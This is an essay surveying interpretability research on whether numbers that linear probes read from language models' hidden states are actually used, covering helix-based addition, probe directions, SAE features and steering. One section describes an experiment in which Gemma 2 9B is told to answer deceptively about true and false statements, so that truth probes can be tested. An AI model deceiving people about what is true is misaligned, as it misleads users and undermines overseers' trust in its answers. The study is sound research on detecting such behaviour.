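Darade and Thorat's digit task is the clearest case of numbers that a probe can read but the model doesn't pass on. Their small transformers output the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. With N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15, because 255 is 15 × 16 + 15. Three networks with different random starting weights averaged 99.8% accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in the training data.

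Linear probes find the steps of the textbook calculation in the right order across the layers. B^D is most readable at layer 0 and the quotient N/B^D at layer 2, both at the token for D. The final digit is most readable at layer 9, the last layer, at an output position. The quotient's high R² is already open to doubt, because probes on untrained networks score almost as high.

The researchers then tested how the output positions use the token for D. They blocked attention from the output positions to that token in some layers and left everything else unchanged:

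| Layers with attention to D blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73% |
| 0–2 | 56% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91% |
| 1–9 | 35% |
| All | 32% |

Layer 1 matters most. Its input is the hidden state after layer 0, from which the probe can read the quotient fairly well, though not as well as it can later. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the quotient that the probe finds.

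Darade and Thorat got a clearer answer by patching along the route from the token for D to the output positions. At every layer, they replaced what the output positions read from this token with what those positions would have read in another run. Suppose the original prompt has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, and the other has N = 100 with the same B and D, so its quotient is 6.25 and its answer is 6. If the output positions took the quotient from this token, the patched model should write 6 instead of 15. Patches from runs with a different N or a different B never changed the answer. When only D differed, the model gave the other run's answer 99.8% of the time. So the output positions use this token only to determine which digit to produce, although a probe can read a quotient there that depends on all three inputs.

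A search for the attention connections that the networks need supports the same conclusion. Accuracy was still 93% with about a fifth of the candidate connections left. In these reduced networks, N, B and D reach the output positions mostly separately and are combined only there.

It is still unknown what the networks compute at the output positions. They may well compute a quotient there, so the experiment doesn't rule out the textbook calculation. It does show that the quotient at the token for D is not a step in that calculation. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and Darade and Thorat suggest that operations useful at the output may also run at the token for D, where their result isn't used. The same could happen in a large language model, but these networks have ten layers and were built for a single task.

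### A helix that the model adds with

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, provide the best evidence that a model does use a number's code. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three models have a single token for each of these numbers. The researchers modelled the hidden state at the token for $a$ as a weighted sum of nine functions of $a$:

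$$h_a \approx C\,\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The regression has one linear term, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. With a single period, these terms describe an ordinary helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the four-period version a helix. Unlike a probe, the regression predicts the hidden state from the number.

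To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on a prompt with a different first number, $a' + b$, and replaced the hidden state at $a'$ with the helix's prediction for $a$. If the helix captures what the model needs, the score of the answer $a + b$ should rise. For comparison, they inserted the actual hidden state for $a$, its first nine principal components, a fit with only the circles, and a ninth-degree polynomial in $a$. These are the increases for GPT-J at the best layer, in logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities):

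| Task | Actual state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a / 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, x = | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

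For addition, patching in the helix achieved 86% of the effect of patching in the actual hidden state, while the polynomial achieved only 37%. The result held when the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Ablating the helix's directions did about as much damage as ablating the whole hidden state, so GPT-J's addition seems to depend on them.

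The straight-line part contributes little, since the circles alone do almost as well. This matters for linear probes because a probe for the plain value gets much of its accuracy from the straight-line part. In a side experiment, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997 and tried to add numbers using their positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Such low accuracy is expected, because for the numbers 0 to 99 an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of 1.6, and two such errors combine to about 2.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the total rounds to the right whole number only 18% of the time.

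A helix also appears at the last token, where the model must produce the sum. At some layers, a nine-term helix in $a + b$ matches the effect of the hidden states there better than 27 principal components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds $a$ and $b$ by rotating their helices like the hands of a clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

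This account is incomplete. The helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the small equation, so the hidden state must contain something else that the model uses for those tasks. The researchers suspect that the model combines the two helices using an identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but they could not isolate that step. The helix for the sum explains less in Llama than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama also adds in other ways. The account also covers only numbers that are a single token, so it doesn't apply directly to Gemma 2.

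Kumar and colleagues tested the same three models at the equals sign. They compared several simple shapes. A plain helix with one period was rarely the best fit, and a helix whose radius changes with the value usually fitted better. Ablating all the directions that their probes found for a quantity lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the directions of the fitted shape, at most five, lowered it by 7.7 points. In Llama, the larger ablation lowered accuracy by only 5.0 points, which also suggests that Llama relies less on these directions or has alternatives.

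Patching can set a complete number. In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), researchers searched the late layers of multimodal models for directions that control numerical answers. When they copied the values in a 22-dimensional subspace from one run into another, the models wrote the first run's full number 69% to 86% of the time. Levy and Geva's single-digit edits succeeded far less often. But the researchers chose the 22 dimensions for their effect on the output, whereas an ordinary probe is trained only to predict the number.

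### The best direction for reading may not steer

Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state holds the number $x$ plus an unrelated quantity $m$, and a second coordinate holds $m$ alone. The perfect probe subtracts the second from the first, so it gives the second coordinate a weight of −1 even though that coordinate contains no information about $x$. Steering along the probe's weights raises the first coordinate and lowers the second by the same amount. The later layers then receive the same hidden state as if $x$ had increased and $m$ had decreased.

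Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, describe a second way in which a probe's direction can go wrong. They express the hidden states in principal components, which are uncorrelated, so that each weight of a ridge probe has a simple formula:

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, y)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state's component along one principal direction, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $y$ is the target and $n$ is the number of examples. If the component is unrelated to the target, their sample covariance will still be about $\sigma \sigma_y/\sqrt{n}$ by chance, where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the target. With $n = 8{,}000$, $\sigma_y = 1$ and no penalty, the weight is about 0.011 for a component with a standard deviation of 1, but 1.1 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01. So without a penalty, least squares puts its largest accidental weights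 on the directions that vary least. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the two weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.00009.

They tested this on birth years in Llama 2 7B with the prompt "[name] was born in 19", for people born between 1900 and 1999. At the last token of the name, they replaced the hidden state's component along one direction with the component from another person's prompt. For example, they patched from a person born in the 1980s into the prompt for a person born in the 1920s, then measured how far the model's expected decade was from the 1980s. For comparison, they also trained a direction solely to make this patch succeed.

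| Direction | R² on the fitting data | Typical error after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ | 0.75 | 2.7 decades |
| Trained on the patch's effect | 0.31 | 2.5 decades |

The typical error without any patch is also 3.7 decades, so the direction with the highest R² has practically no effect. Testing on held-out data would have revealed part of the problem. In a separate run, R² on the test set was about 0.62 without a penalty and 0.72 with ridge. But held-out data don't always help. In a small transformer trained to track the hidden state of a random process, the unpenalised probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's squared error on held-out data, but still had almost no effect on the output.

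The researchers chose the ridge penalty based on its effect on the output. A penalty chosen, as usual, for accuracy on validation data might steer less well. Even the best direction only partly controls the decade. The formula doesn't apply directly to SAE probes because SAE features are correlated. But a feature that is rarely active also varies little, and could get a large accidental weight in the same way.

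### Readable but not stated

When Yuchi and colleagues had models compare numbers in different notations, probes identified the larger number far more reliably than the models did in their answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on such questions, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}$$

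The extra term rewards a model if a linear classifier at about 90% of its depth can tell which number is larger. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | Probe | Asked | Asked after fine-tuning | Asked after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
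| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The probes had an advantage over the models before fine-tuning because they learned from thousands of labelled comparisons, while the models saw one worked example in the prompt. Llama 2 and Mistral nearly always gave the second number whatever the values were, and more examples in the prompt improved the results. The larger GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time with one example. So part of the gap comes from small models not understanding the task, rather than from losing the number before they produce an answer.

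A high R² did not guarantee that a probe's predictions were precise enough to compare two close numbers. On Mistral, a probe for the logarithm of each number reached an R² above 0.998, but across the models, comparing the two predicted values was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. Classifiers trained directly on the comparison did better, and much better in four of the seven models. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those four models compare the numbers internally.

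Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of the answers from 57% to 92%. Adding the probe's loss raised it another 3.2 points, though Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The improvement suggests that making the comparison easier to read from the hidden states helps a model answer, but training changed the hidden states and the answers together. The researchers acknowledge that they did not intervene on the hidden states of an already trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether or how the original models used the comparison.

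Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, report a still wider gap for geometric relations. They gave eight models the coordinates of lines and curves from technical drawings and asked how two of the lines or curves relate, with eight options such as parallel, tangent or unconstrained. The targets are categories, but the models have to work them out from numbers. The score is macro-F1, which averages over the options; 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0.125. Probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own answers scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such preferences raised the models' range to 0.14 to 0.38, so the preferences explain only part of the gap.

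Probes on untrained networks already scored 0.48 to 0.55, so part of the probes' score doesn't come from anything the models learned. The researchers also disrupted one element in a drawing and then restored its hidden state at a single layer. Restoring it at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. But this test measured only the probe's prediction, so it doesn't show whether the hidden state affects the model's answer. When the researchers steered the models from "unconstrained" towards "parallel", at most 7% of answers changed to "parallel", about as many as when they steered in random directions.

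Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised the scores of their own answers from between 0.09 and 0.14 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Probes fitted to the same 400 pairs on the original hidden states scored 0.61 to 0.63, so the models' answers were at least as good as the probes'. The experiment can't show whether fine-tuning connected an existing representation to the output or created a new one.

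### Do SAE features come closer to what the model uses?

An SAE splits a hidden state into features that researchers can ablate one by one, so it might reveal which part of a probe's direction the model depends on. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tried this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), with a probe for true and false statements, not for a number. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. At layer 20, they took a direction $w$ that separates true statements from false ones and approximated its reading by a weighted sum of 16,384 SAE features. The weight of feature $j$, whose direction is $d_j$, is $w \cdot d_j$. They ranked the features once by the size of this weight, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe, and once by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".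 The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

Then they subtracted groups of 16 features from the hidden state. Subtracting features high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. The probe's reading changed more for the probe-only features (24%) than for the shared ones (5%). When the researchers made the rankings on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the three groups kept the same order in their effect on the answers, but the gap between the shared features (12%) and the probe-only ones (8.5%) was narrower.

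A second experiment, averaged over five runs, makes the conclusion less stark:

| What the researchers removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features that line up best with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 features with the strongest predicted effect on the answer | 5.4% | 6% |
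| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

For the second row, the researchers selected the features that best reproduce the probe's reading, considering how active each feature is as well as its direction. These features had the largest effect on both the probe and the model, so what the probe reads does affect the model here. The best-aligned features did poorly because their ranking ignores activity, and a feature can line up perfectly with the probe but hardly ever be active.

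Removing the single raw probe direction had at least as much effect as removing any group of 16 SAE features, so the table is also no reason to prefer the features for finding what the model uses. The features do help locate the effect within that direction. These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE. The effect was also crude. In a run with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell.

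Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, searched Gemma 3 1B and 4B for features behind wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. Probes on the features at the end of the prompt predicted to some extent whether an answer was wrong, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72. They predicted two numerical quantities less well, with a median R² of 0.12 for the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest score of a wrong answer, and 0.29 for how evenly the model spread its probability over the options.

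Many predictive features followed the letter of the correct option, the layout of the prompt or the topic. The researchers filtered these out and intervened on 55 of the remaining features, one at a time, by removing each feature, setting it to its average or strengthening it. Interventions in the question or the options moved the margin by 0.19 on average, against 0.15 for random active features. The answer rarely changed. In about 41,000 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong. The direction of the effect also changed when the researchers rearranged the options or reworded the prompt.

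For comparison, they adapted HalluSAE, another method for detecting errors with SAE features. Its features moved the margin about ten times as far at the end of the prompt, but did not correct significantly more answers, and 95.5% of them failed the filter for layout and topic. A feature can thus predict errors and strongly affect the scores without causing the errors.

Neither study tests a number such as a sum. The closest evidence for numbers is more favourable. Interfering with SAE features that track Q-values worsened Llama 3 70B's choices. In the line-breaking study, researchers used features to find a curve, and altering it changed where the model breaks lines. Ablating one feature at a time can also miss a number that the model uses, because if several features cover neighbouring parts of the number's range, the others may be enough for the model to keep working.

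### When an intervention misleads

A model may use a number even if ablating one copy of it leaves the answer unchanged, because the model may hold other copies. Suppose ten directions carry the first operand, 300, and a later layer averages them. Replacing one copy with 500 raises the average only to 320, so the answer may hardly change, even though the layer uses that copy as much as any other. Kumar and colleagues point out that an experiment would have to remove all the copies at once to show that the model doesn't need the number.

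Dalton fitted probes for the carry into a column, then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction at one token and one layer, and compared the effect with that of three random directions at right angles to it. If the model used the probe's direction, the push should have made the answer with the corresponding digit changed more likely. The result was negative, but it rules out only a carry that the model stores at one token and layer, along one direction. The probe was also only modestly better than guessing.

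A larger intervention can overcome the redundancy, but it requires unrealistic values. In the example with ten copies, a single copy would have to be set to 2,300 to raise the average to 500, and no three-digit operand produces a copy that large. The rest of the network never received such an input in training, so its response may be poor evidence of how it normally works. An extreme value can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use, as Emneby and colleagues discuss. The intervention then succeeds even though the model normally ignores the direction. Random directions are not a sufficient control, because they are unlikely to activate the same pathway.

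Even a moderate push can take a hidden state somewhere unnatural if the number lies on a curve. On a digit circle, 0 and 5 are opposite each other, and a straight path between them passes through the centre, where there is no digit at all. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) contrasts two ways of moving a fraction $t$ of the way from one state to another:

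$$\text{linear:}\quad (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{along the curve:}\quad s\left((1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1\right)$$

Here $z$ is the position along the curve and $s$ converts a position into a hidden state, so the second path never leaves the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared the two methods by moving the centre of a model's predictions between 300 and 700. The model predicts numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. Steering in a straight line gave predictions that no longer resembled such a bell curve, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to the target.

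Researchers can check whether an altered hidden state still looks normal. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3's hidden states after intervention had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, close to the variation between ordinary prompts. Interventions at the next token disturbed the hidden states about as much but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the effect on confidence.

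The similarity figures alone would be weak evidence that a steered number had stayed within its usual range. In that study, hidden states from different prompts had similarities of 0.997 or more in most cases, presumably because a few very large components dominate them. A number stored in a weak direction could therefore move far outside its usual range with little effect on either figure. Comparing the component along the steered direction with its range on ordinary prompts is more informative. Emneby and colleagues' patches stay within that range automatically, because each one copies a value that the model produced for a real person.
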